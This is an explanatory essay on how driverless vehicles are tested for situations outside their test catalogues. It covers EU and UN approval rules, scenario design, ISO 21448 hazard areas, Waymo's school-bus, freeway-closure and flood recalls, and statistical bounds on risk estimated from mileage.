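# Testing autonomous systems on situations they have never met

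## Autonomous systems, scenarios and test catalogues

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless car, a drone or a warehouse robot, that senses its surroundings and acts in them without a person steering it from moment to moment. Before it operates among the public, its maker and often a regulator test it, mostly by setting up situations that somebody thought of in advance and watching what it does. This approach leaves out situations that nobody thought of. Most of the evidence and vocabulary on this problem comes from work on road vehicles.

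An imaginary driverless shuttle bus operates in a European town. On the test track, it stopped for a dustbin, a fallen bicycle and a toppled traffic sign, and it rolled over a manhole lid without braking hard. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the European Commission's approval rule for fully automated vehicles in the EU, gives all of these objects as examples. Now the shuttle rounds a bend and meets a marquee blown from a nearby field. The canvas lies flat on one lane and heaves up and down on the other, and there may be a steel pole underneath. A human driver who had never seen this would probably stop and look. It is hard to tell from the test results what the shuttle will do, because stopping for a dustbin is evidence about dustbins and whatever resembles a dustbin to the sensors.

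### What the system does, and where

The shuttle's automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive it. The ADS handles all real-time driving tasks, from steering to signalling, but does not choose the destination. Engineers usually divide its work into four stages. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) into a picture of objects, lanes and free space. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts these into steering, power and braking. An error in one stage can affect the stages after it. If perception classifies the flat canvas as road surface, planning can work exactly as designed and still send the shuttle across it.

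In the older approach to these stages, programmers write rules by hand, such as braking for any object in the lane above a certain height. Anyone can read such a rule and see what it covers. For a learned system, engineers collect many examples, such as labelled images or hours of human driving, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the numerical parameters of a neural network until its outputs match the examples. Nobody writes a rule for marquees, but the network will still produce an output for one. That output may be right, because the canvas resembles tarpaulins in the training data, or it may be badly wrong despite a high confidence score. An inspector cannot tell which by reading the parameters. Many vehicles combine the two methods, with learned perception inside hand-written safety limits, while some developers train a single network to turn sensor data into a driving path.

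The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed the automated driving system (ADS): the roads, area, speeds, weather, light and hours. Under the EU rule, the manufacturer sets these limits, and the ADS must detect when conditions fall outside them, for example when fog comes down. It must then perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", slowing to a standstill in the safest possible place, normally with a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². This is a common form of fallback, which is what a system does when it cannot continue normally.

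A narrow domain makes testing easier. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) explains in its guidance on the EU rule that a system may need to turn across traffic unaided if its domain includes junctions without signals, but may not need to if it keeps to motorways. The marquee, however, is inside the shuttle's domain. The weather is dry, it is daylight and the route is approved, so a check of weather, light, location and road type shows no problem.

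### From a described event to an exact test

A scenario is a description of a sequence of events, used as a test. The Commission distinguishes nominal scenarios (ordinary traffic), critical scenarios (including unexpected and very unlikely conditions) and failure scenarios, in which part of the vehicle or the ADS breaks down. Engineers write scenarios of every class at three levels of detail, called functional, logical and concrete.

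The cut-in manoeuvre shows how functional, logical and concrete scenarios differ. The functional scenario states in words that a slower car moves from the neighbouring lane into the space just ahead of the automated vehicle. The logical scenario adds parameter ranges, such as 40 to 60 km/h for the automated vehicle, 10 to 30 km/h for the other car, and 5 to 50 metres for the gap between them. Engineers can run only a concrete scenario, which fixes every value, for example at 60 km/h, 20 km/h and 15 metres.

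The concrete version also needs a standard for passing. The Commission uses time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. Here the closing speed is 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, and the time to collision is 15 / 11.1 = 1.35 seconds. The ADS must avoid the crash if that time, at the moment when the other car is more than 30 cm into the lane, exceeds

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the closing speed, β the assumed maximum braking (6 m/s² for an ordinary car), ρ the delay before braking starts (0.1 s) and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 s). The first term comes from elementary mechanics: shedding a closing speed v takes a distance of v²/(2β), and dividing by v turns that distance into a time. The last term is halved because the brakes already do some work while they build up. In the example the sum is 0.93 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.18 seconds, equivalent to a gap of about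 13 metres. A cut-in at 15 metres is therefore one that the system has to survive without contact, while at 10 metres the strict duty to avoid a collision lapses.

The duty can apply to one vehicle but not another in the same manoeuvre. For a shuttle with standing passengers, the Commission assumes braking of only 2.4 m/s² in a cut-in, which raises the threshold to 2.47 seconds, or about 27 metres. The duty also applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

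The number of concrete tests grows quickly with the number of parameters. Three parameters with ten values each give a thousand tests, and adding the wetness of the road, the angle of the sun and the width of the other car, also at ten values each, gives a million. A list of functional scenarios can therefore look complete even when most of its concrete versions have never been run. The marquee is a different problem, because if it is missing from the functional list, no amount of sampling within the ranges of a cut-in will produce it.

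### Tracks, roads and simulators

On a test track, engineers stage concrete scenarios with real vehicles and soft dummies. The EU tests include a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist dummy at 15 km/h, and a lead vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² or more until it stops. Track tests are repeatable and physically real, but they are slow and contain only the objects that engineers chose to include. Road tests expose the system to unscripted traffic, but a tester cannot produce a rare event on demand and may drive for years without meeting a particular one.

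Simulation can be open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, engineers replay a recorded drive and score the system's output at each moment, for instance by comparing its proposed path with the one the human driver took. The output doesn't affect what happens next. If the software would have let the car drift slightly to the left, the next frame still comes from where the human driver was, so the drift never accumulates and the engineers don't find out whether the car would have recovered. In a closed-loop test, the simulator carries out the system's action, moves the vehicle, generates new sensor data from the new position and may make other road users react. Small errors can therefore grow into crashes, as they can on the road. However, the sensor data and the reactions come from models, so the results are only as reliable as those models.

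The Commission accepts simulation mainly for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or road. Manufacturers must show that simulated results correlate with those of physical tests, and an authority cannot grant approval based on simulation alone.

### How a catalogue comes together

A test catalogue is the fixed set of scenarios that a company uses to develop a system or an authority uses to approve it. The JRC's guidance divides the sources of these scenarios into knowledge (system design and expert risk analysis) and data (recorded driving and accidents).

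Crash records show which events hurt people, but crashes are under-reported, databases use different definitions, and data on the most severe events are scarce. The records also describe failures by human drivers. The JRC highlights near-accidents that a driver and another road user avoided by interacting, perhaps through a glance or a wave. These events do not appear in crash statistics, and the JRC considers them likely to become accidents in automated driving. Driving logs can capture some of these near-accidents and show how often ordinary events occur. One method in the guidance is to run a new software version in simulation against complete logs of earlier test drives, pick out the moments it passed only narrowly, and vary them to make new tests.

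Experts can identify events that have not yet happened. They start from a harm and work back to its possible causes, or start from the failure of a component and work forward to its effects. They can also build scenarios from individual features, called descriptors, by combining driving environments with manoeuvres and with the events that precede collisions. They do this without regard to likelihood, so that they do not omit a type of event merely because it seems improbable. The JRC wants the later risk analysis to include even the strange combinations, if only under the label "implausible".

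Combining descriptors can produce only scenarios that those descriptors can express. The Commission's example table of objects and events lists debris only as static in the lane, while animals and shopping carts may also move. It has no entry for debris that moves in the wind. Under the JRC's approach, when an event from the road cannot be described in the existing terms, analysts add a descriptor and combine it with all the others. This is sensible, but it helps only after the first such event has occurred. The guidance gives no method for reducing the many generated scenarios to a finite catalogue, and manufacturers remain responsible for a consistent list.

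### What approval requires beyond the list

In EU approval, the listed scenarios are a minimum. The approval authority chooses the combinations of test parameters and may add scenarios from within the ODD. The manufacturer must also generate its own scenarios to cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations", document the method, and consider parameter values beyond those already in databases. It also has to satisfy the authority that the vehicle stays under safe control in conditions that nobody tested.

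The manufacturer must also set a target for residual risk, and the Commission suggests an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation. It must hold a certificate for its safety management system, which covers how it finds and handles risks over the life of the product. After launch, it must report critical occurrences without delay. It has a month to report problems that need a remedy, and it must report on overall performance every year.

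The choice of test scenarios depends largely on what counts as "reasonably foreseeable". The JRC treats foreseeability as a continuum, and its example of an extremely unlikely event is a sudden cut-in combined with full braking on a clear, fast road. By that measure, a loose marquee on the road would be easy to leave out, though an analyst in a town known for outdoor weddings might well think of it.

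The EU rule came with a limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year under the small-series scheme for driverless vehicles. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a March amendment, the European Commission prepared to lift that limit, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The choice fits the state of the evidence, since speeds in this use may not exceed 30 km/h. At such speeds the Commission could set a stricter standard than the cut-in formula, requiring the system to avoid all collisions with anything in or entering its path in the direction of travel.

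On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, describe two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 binds countries that approve vehicles before sale under a 1958 agreement, including the EU states and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for parties to a 1998 agreement, including the United States, China and Canada, which each decide whether and how to write it into national law. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives a starting date about a month after adoption, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027.

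The UN rules depend less on a fixed list than the EU rule does. At a March 2026 session documented by GlobalAutoRegs, a register of vehicle regulations, Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), regulators will audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, so the UN rules, like the EU rule, depend on what counts as "reasonably foreseeable".

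The standard for comparison is a "competent and careful human driver", which leaves much undefined. A proposed amendment to the draft guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the comparison, with no single approach presumed better. Sandhu and colleagues write that the framework also assumes the software does not keep learning in the vehicle and changing how it drives. If it did, a test result might no longer apply to the system a week later.

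Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains no test catalogue. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and ministers must publish safety principles that aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act makes a named company answerable for how the vehicle drives and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents in order to learn from them, not to assign blame. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help enable deployment in Britain too.

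### Known and unknown hazards

Much of this regulation draws on ISO 21448, an engineering standard that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022 as "Safety of the intended functionality". The Commission requires ADS assessors to know its earlier version. The standard covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. The JRC divides the causes into two kinds, both of which could apply to the marquee: insufficient specification, as when the designers never considered a scenario, and insufficient implementation, as when a sensor performs poorly in certain conditions.

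ISO sorts scenarios into four areas according to whether the developers know of the scenario and whether the system's behaviour in it is hazardous. Area 1 holds the known scenarios that are not hazardous, area 2 the known hazardous ones, area 3 the unknown hazardous ones, and area 4 the unknown ones that are not hazardous. Developers reduce area 2 by improving the design or by restricting the ODD, for instance by keeping the shuttle in its depot during gales. They reduce area 3 by finding hazardous scenarios through searches, simulations or test drives, which moves those scenarios into area 2, where engineers can deal with them. A good search will therefore lengthen the list of known hazards for a while, which managers may mistake for a decline in safety.

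The aim is to shrink area 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable, since no developer can show that it is empty. Developers also cannot measure it by listing its scenarios, because a scenario leaves the area as soon as somebody writes it down. Which scenarios belong to area 3 depends on whose knowledge counts. The marquee was in area 3 for the shuttle's manufacturer until that summer morning, but a competitor with a similar event in its logs might have had it in area 2 for years.

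## What counts as a never-before-seen situation

A situation is new only in relation to something, such as a set of training data, a test catalogue, a team of designers or one person's experience. The marquee was new to the shuttle and probably to the engineers who built it, but the firm that hired it out, or a driver in the queue behind, may have seen one blow away before.

Stated exactly, a situation x is novel relative to a reference set R if fewer than k members of R lie within a distance ε of it:

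|{r ∈ R : d(x, r) ≤ ε}| < k

Here d measures how different two situations are. With k = 1, a situation is novel only if the set contains nothing similar. With k = 50, it still counts as novel if the set holds a few similar examples, perhaps too few for a network to learn from. The choice of d matters more than the choice of k. Every moment on the road is new if d compares camera images pixel by pixel, but the marquee is as familiar as the dustbin if d registers only whether there is an object in the lane. Ideally, two situations would count as close when the same response suits both, but engineers rarely have such a measure, so they usually compare objects, positions and movements.

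### New to whom

A situation can be in the catalogue of test scenarios but new to the training data. For example, engineers can lay a fallen traffic sign on a test track even if no such sign appears in the recordings that trained the network. Conversely, a fleet with a million hours of recordings may well have filmed a tarpaulin sliding across a road, and the network may have learned something from it, although nobody wrote a scenario about it.

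Designers often know about things their system has never met. For example, a team that collected all its data in Arizona still knows about snow. Local people know about things the designers don't. Koopman, an engineer with about 30 years in self-driving safety, gives examples in the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. They include parking chairs that residents put in the street to reserve a space, families walking to worship on Friday evenings, and students running from the bus across a busy road a few minutes before lectures start.

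People meet new situations too. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes encountering a "traffic break" after moving to California. In this manoeuvre, which is routine for the officers, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, usually so that somebody can clear debris or a crash ahead. Hogan, who had never heard of this, was confused, slowed down and stayed behind the police.

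The relevant reference set depends on what the tester wants to know. Novelty relative to the training data affects how much to trust the network's output, and novelty relative to the catalogue affects how much a passed test proves. Designers could not have written a rule for a situation they had never thought of. If people had never met it either, it is hard to say what a "competent and careful human driver" would have done.

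### Rare, hard, extreme and unknown

Rarity describes how often something happens in the world, and even common things can be missing from a dataset. Koopman gives the example of high-visibility vests, which will be absent if the recording cars avoid roadworks. His own team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because it had not been trained in rain or near construction. A rare event can also be familiar to a system, as a tyre blowout would be if engineers had staged it five hundred times.

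A situation's difficulty is also separate from its novelty. In the EU's cut-in example, a car that moves in 10 metres ahead may leave too little room to avoid a crash, even if the system has trained on many similar cut-ins. A car painted with zebra stripes may not appear in the training data at all, yet the system may only need to keep a normal following distance.

In general engineering, an "edge case" is a value at its extreme or at the boundary between two behaviours, and a "corner case" combines two or more edge cases. A test at the highest permitted speed is an edge case, and a good catalogue of tests will include it. In the self-driving industry, the term has come to mean something rare or unusual, and Koopman objects that companies use it to play down embarrassing incidents. He proposes using it for anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, which defines novelty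 relative to one particular set of data.

"Out of distribution" is a statistical term for data that come from different conditions than the training data, such as images taken in rain given to a network trained on images taken in sunshine. The term doesn't cover every never-before-seen situation, because an event can occur under the conditions the engineers sampled and still be so rare that the sample missed it.

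An "unknown unknown" is a gap in people's knowledge, a hazard that nobody on the team thought to ask about. It corresponds to area 3 of the ISO scheme. Once somebody reports the hazard, it is known but still dangerous, because the network may go on mishandling it for months until engineers make a software change that works.

### Four gaps in the training data

Koopman pictures training data as dots on a chart, with one cluster for dry days and another for wet days. Point A lies between the clusters, such as a damp road with no puddles after the rain has stopped. A learned system could treat it as completely dry or completely wet, when the right response may be something in between. Point B lies far from both clusters, such as a frozen or flooded road, and the system may have no basis for extrapolating to it.

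The sample can also miss a rare event that occurs in ordinary conditions, such as spilled oil on a dry road. Koopman compares this with learning about the Powerball lottery from a million tickets. The odds of winning the top prize are about 1 in 292 million, so a million tickets have a 99.7% chance of including no jackpot. Someone who saw only those tickets might conclude that jackpots don't exist. Because there are many kinds of rare events on the road, their combined risk matters even when the risk of each is negligible.

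Oil and ice on the road may both be missing from a driving dataset, but they call for different remedies. If the recording cars drove on dry days and never met oil by chance, more driving of the same sort will eventually find some. More summer driving won't produce ice, though, if the cars never drove in winter. An engineer can't tell from the dataset alone which kind of gap it has, and needs to know how the team collected the data.

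Koopman's remaining kind involves only familiar objects, such as the pedestrians, poles and stop signs found in any adequate training set. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, the vehicle should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they intend to, and go. If a road worker is holding the sign on a loose pole, the vehicle should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The two images may be almost identical, so a measure d based on appearance would place the scenes close together, while one based on the right response would place them far apart.

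Several clues can help, though none is certain. The worker will probably wear high-visibility clothing, but the roadworks may be hidden round a corner. The base of the pole may rest on the road rather than beside it. An up-to-date, detailed map, if the vehicle has one, may show whether a permanent sign belongs there. Koopman also describes a sign that a school crossing guard holds loosely at their side, which drivers should disregard, and a stop sign printed on a student's T-shirt.

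A hundred familiar features can be combined into 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, most of which need no special response. Combining descriptors, as in the JRC's guidance, will generate the road worker case only if one descriptor distinguishes a fixed pole from a hand-held one.

### Is every mistake an edge case?

Koopman goes further, arguing that unless equipment is defective, any mistake by an automated vehicle shows by definition that it met something it was under-trained on. He expects objections, and thinks they are really about whether the training can be improved.

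Defining an edge case as whatever the system got wrong would make the term empty. Blaming a crash on an edge case would not help explain the crash, and nobody could look for edge cases before failures occurred. The definition also doesn't fit Koopman's wording elsewhere. He writes that a vehicle "might" handle an edge case improperly, which implies that it might also handle one well.

The claim that autonomous systems fail only in situations they have never met is meaningful if it is about what the training data contain, but it is probably false. A network might learn from fifty thousand images of partly hidden stop signs and still do badly because annotators labelled a third of them wrongly. It might learn a misleading shortcut from plentiful data, or a programmer might write a rule that overrides a correct perception. The same view can also precede different events, so no amount of data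 will show which pedestrian is about to step off the kerb.

Koopman may be using "under-trained" more broadly, to cover any training that failed to produce the right behaviour. That reading is more plausible, and it supports his main point that a company cannot excuse a failure by calling the situation rare. But it doesn't help an engineer decide whether to collect more data. The engineer could count the similar examples in the training set without looking at the outcomes, then check whether mistakes are concentrated where the count is low. If they are, missing data are a likely cause. If mistakes are just as common where examples are plentiful, the fault is more likely to be in the learning process, the labels or the rules.

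Outsiders usually cannot do this count because companies keep their training data private. They can still look for indirect signs, such as whether an earlier software version handled the situation, or whether the vehicle detected the hazard and then responded wrongly. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has left more of this evidence than most companies, partly because it has had to explain its failures to regulators.

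### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 17 October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove round a stopped bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

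NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers fill in themselves, gives Waymo's explanation of why its cars stopped or began to stop for school buses and then set off again too early. Waymo submitted the report on 10 December 2025 for 3,067 vehicles. It had already designed the system to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, but a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After the change, the system could classify a car waiting for a bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car to make room.

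The first event Waymo traced to this fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. Engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It reported 12 related citations and no collisions to NHTSA.

On this account, the situation was not new. The law was old, the designers had considered school buses, and the cars had recognised enough to stop or slow down. The fault came from a software change that broke something that used to work, which engineers call a regression. This fits Koopman's claim poorly, although the new prediction method may itself have had too few examples of waiting near a bus. A closed-loop test that kept the car waiting until the bus had left would have had a fair chance of exposing the fault before release.

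The violations continued, reaching 24 in the Austin school district in Texas by mid-January 2026, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* in STN, a trade publication on school transport. The district had complained in a memo of 20 November that five of them came after a letter from Waymo on 5 November, though some of those five may have involved cars that were still waiting for the update. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during the hours when children travel, and STN quotes a district official, Hafezizadeh, as saying that Waymo "disagreed". NHTSA asked Waymo in an email on 24 November whether it would comply with the demand and whether it had a suitable fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). When Waymo announced the recall, it said that it would not suspend the service and that it believed its recent fixes were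 sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The district also tried to help train the cars to stop for school buses. Hafezizadeh made Waymo an offer in early December, and a report by Marshall in *Wired* on 29 March 2026 described the district's attempt as a failure. Koopman cites this report as evidence that training for a known edge case may not work. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network learns the whole task from sensor data to driving. Such a network may be hard to correct once it has learned an unwanted behavior, because nobody knows which examples will change it.

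This is possible, but the evidence for it is weak. The fault Waymo described in its recall was a conflict between waiting for a bus and keeping out of its way, and more recordings of buses might not have settled which should take priority. A later violation had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant, a person who advises it from a distance, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus.

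The incident happened in clear weather and daylight. Either the car's perception system had low confidence about flashing lights and stop arms, which any American catalogue ought to include, or Waymo had programmed the car to ask a person as a precaution. In both cases a person made the final mistake, so the incident is weak evidence of whether new training data had worked.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA said most of the school bus incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The query is not a finding that the fix failed, and the agency marked the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted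 Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March".

The incident rate could have fallen even if most incidents came after the fix. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and roughly 35 school weeks passed between the fix and the query. If the regulator's count covers the whole period, the weekly number of incidents could have fallen by almost three quarters and the majority would still come after the fix. The fleet also grew during that time. Waymo's reply has weaknesses too. An incident need not lead to a citation, and the first known one, on 22 September 2025, did not. Schools were also on holiday for part of the time since March.

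### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into planned freeway construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures to make the cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active work zone. The dates and numbers come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed for the recall of 3,871 vehicles it decided on in June.

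In the same NHTSA filing, Waymo wrote that the cars had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These failures may need different fixes. If the cars didn't recognise the zone, they may have lacked examples of that arrangement of signs and cones. If they recognised it but gave priority to another hazard, such as a slow vehicle ahead, the system had ranked its goals wrongly, and more pictures of cones might help little.

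The remedy addressed both possibilities. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected it might be in one. Waymo also told NHTSA it had found better ways to identify planned closures in advance. These help less when police or workers close a lane without notice. Waymo began returning to the freeways on 25 June.

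Waymo's cars had trouble with closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". In ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the DMV says that three cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 despite earlier corrective measures, and that a car tried to pass the police during a traffic break on Interstate 280. Waymo noted that nobody had been hurt and paused freeway trips in its other markets. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo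 pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that the company had been offering freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas.

Waymo then issued a second recall for closed lanes, at the same time as one for manual traffic control. Rivers reports that each recall covered 4,488 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of the system. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871 vehicles, but this is the figure in the June filing and may have been carried over by mistake.

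According to The Machine Record, Waymo described the closed-lane recall as a response to "unusual circumstances". Such circumstances may well be unusual per mile driven, but closed lanes are familiar to human drivers. Waymo's engineers had also known since April that they were a hazard, and had already issued one recall over them. They therefore belonged to area 2 of the ISO scheme, which covers known hazardous scenarios.

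The October closures may still have been new to the network in some respect. They might have used layouts of cones and signs that the team had not recorded. The team might also have added the right examples without the network learning what they had in common, or the cars might still have been prioritizing another hazard. More data would help most if the team had not recorded the layouts, while a wrong priority would require a design change. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy and keeping the cars off the freeways.

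### Flood water and hand signals

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Flooding is one of Koopman's examples of point B, the far outlier for which a system has no basis to respond. But Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, that the car had detected water that might be too deep to cross and had then continued at reduced speed.

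So the car noticed the hazard but responded wrongly. Slowing down is right for a large puddle, and the system may have done the same for water where it should have stopped. That would be closer to point A, a gap between familiar cases, or to a badly set threshold in a rule. Waymo left the form's cause field empty, as it did in the school-bus and June freeway filings, though in those two it explained the behaviour elsewhere on the form.

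On the day of the incident, the company used weather controls and map changes to restrict when and where its cars operated, so that they would avoid fast roads with a high risk of flooding. This narrowed the ODD while engineers worked on a permanent fix. The restrictions reduce the number of floods the cars encounter but do not improve how the cars respond to one, and they depend on a forecast or map showing the danger in advance.

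The other November recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers directed them by hand. Rivers reports that Waymo had corrected this with a software update before it filed the recall. Officers, gestures and traffic lights are all familiar, but combining them is difficult, as with Koopman's road worker. A car must stop at a green light for an officer's raised hand but not for the same gesture from someone hailing a taxi. An outsider who doesn't know how many such scenes were in the training data cannot tell whether there were too few or the network learned the wrong lesson from many.

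Hogan raises further variations on the officer at the junction. The car might lose sight of the officer, or the person who waves it through a red light might not be an officer. Police might also divert a robotaxi to a freeway, where it is not allowed to drive.

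## Estimating the risk that lies outside the catalogue

A developer can fix every known failure and still not know how much risk remains in situations missing from its catalogue. Statistical methods can estimate part of that risk without identifying the situations. The crudest method counts how often people are harmed, whatever the cause. Other methods count how often something new appears, which requires far fewer miles but depends much more on human judgement.

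### Miles without a death

Suppose a fleet drives n miles and nobody dies. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of that clean record is e^(−λn). Setting this probability at 5% and solving for λ gives the highest rate that the record leaves plausible:

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the rule of three gives 3/n deaths per mile as an upper bound on the true rate, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, more than 95 fleets in 100 would have had a death within n miles. The rule works equally well for hours or flights.

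The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would therefore need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its own rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, used the more exact figure of 1.09 deaths and arrived at 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. To show that it meets the EU's indicative target of one death per ten million hours, a fleet would need 30 million hours without a death. This would take 1,500 shuttles running ten hours a day about five and a half years.

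Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, apply the same factor of three to New York's 13,437 medallion taxis. The taxis drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven critical crashes in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. Showing that an autonomous vehicle matches that record would take some 400 million test miles, about as far as all the medallion taxis together drive in five months.

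Any death during the test raises the required mileage. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one death and 6.3 after two, so RAND's 275 million miles would grow to about 435 million and then 578 million. Less severe harm takes much less driving to assess. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million injury-free miles would be enough, so a company such as Waymo can compare its injury record with human drivers' long before it can compare deaths.

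Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. The measurement requires 96 deaths, which at the human death rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for their hundred cars. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles. A fleet that is 20% safer would average about 43 deaths over that distance, but the actual number varies by chance, so the fleet would fail the test about half the time.

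*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This objection does not apply to the 275 million figure because it comes from a different formula, and Kalra and Paddock used the Gaussian only for cases with more than 30 expected failures.

Others dispute the size of the fleet. Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, reproduces an exchange between two other members of a system-safety mailing list. Jones, who works on evidence-based software engineering, called the 400-year figure "just silly", since 100,000 cars driving for an hour on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini, a software-reliability researcher in London, replied that RAND was asking what a company could prove before being allowed to operate on that scale. Both are right, because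 a large fleet can produce the evidence, but only by exposing the public to the risk in the meantime.

The comparison also needs a fair human baseline. In another message on the list, also headed *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman criticises companies for comparing driving in low-risk conditions with human averages that include high-risk ones. He adds that an average can hide high risk in particular situations, so a fleet could have a lower death rate than the national one while driving negligently around school buses.

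### When the software changes

The rule of three is valid only if the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same throughout the n miles. Chambers takes the strict view that changing one line of code, or one parameter of a neural network, invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours. His example is a July 2019 outage in which one faulty firewall rule at the network company Cloudflare took down a large part of the web. Waymo's school-bus fault is a closer example because a software release introduced it, so the company's earlier miles could not have revealed it.

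On this view, a company that drives two million miles a week and updates its software every four weeks never has more than eight million relevant miles. Even without a death, those miles would support only an upper bound of one death per 2.7 million miles, about 37 times the human rate. The view seems too strict for a small change to the parking routine, which probably leaves freeway driving as it was, but retraining a large network can alter behaviour anywhere. The mileage alone doesn't show how much of the old evidence still applies after an update, so somebody has to argue for that separately.

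Strigini accepts that the assumption of constancy is normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that lacks support under ideal conditions will not gain any under real ones. He prefers to ask how much the driving adds to people's earlier confidence. Suppose a regulator thinks a new vehicle is equally likely to cause one death per 200 million miles or one per 20 million. After 50 million miles without a death, the probability of the safer figure rises to about 90%. A regulator who began at 10% would reach only 51% after the same driving.

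The initial confidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the quality of the design and earlier tests. For extreme targets, it accounts for nearly all of the final confidence. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that, for an airliner with a target of one accident per billion hours, flying before certification adds almost nothing to the initial confidence.

### Kinds of event seen only once

Mileage bounds use only the number of deaths. A driving log also shows which kinds of event occurred and how often, and from this an engineer can estimate the unseen mass, the probability that the next event is of a kind never recorded before. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n observations, then

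unseen mass ≈ f₁ / n

An observation that is the only one of its kind in the log would have been new had it come last. This is true of f₁ of the n observations, a share of f₁/n. The next observation is in nearly the same position, so the chance that it will be new is about f₁/n.

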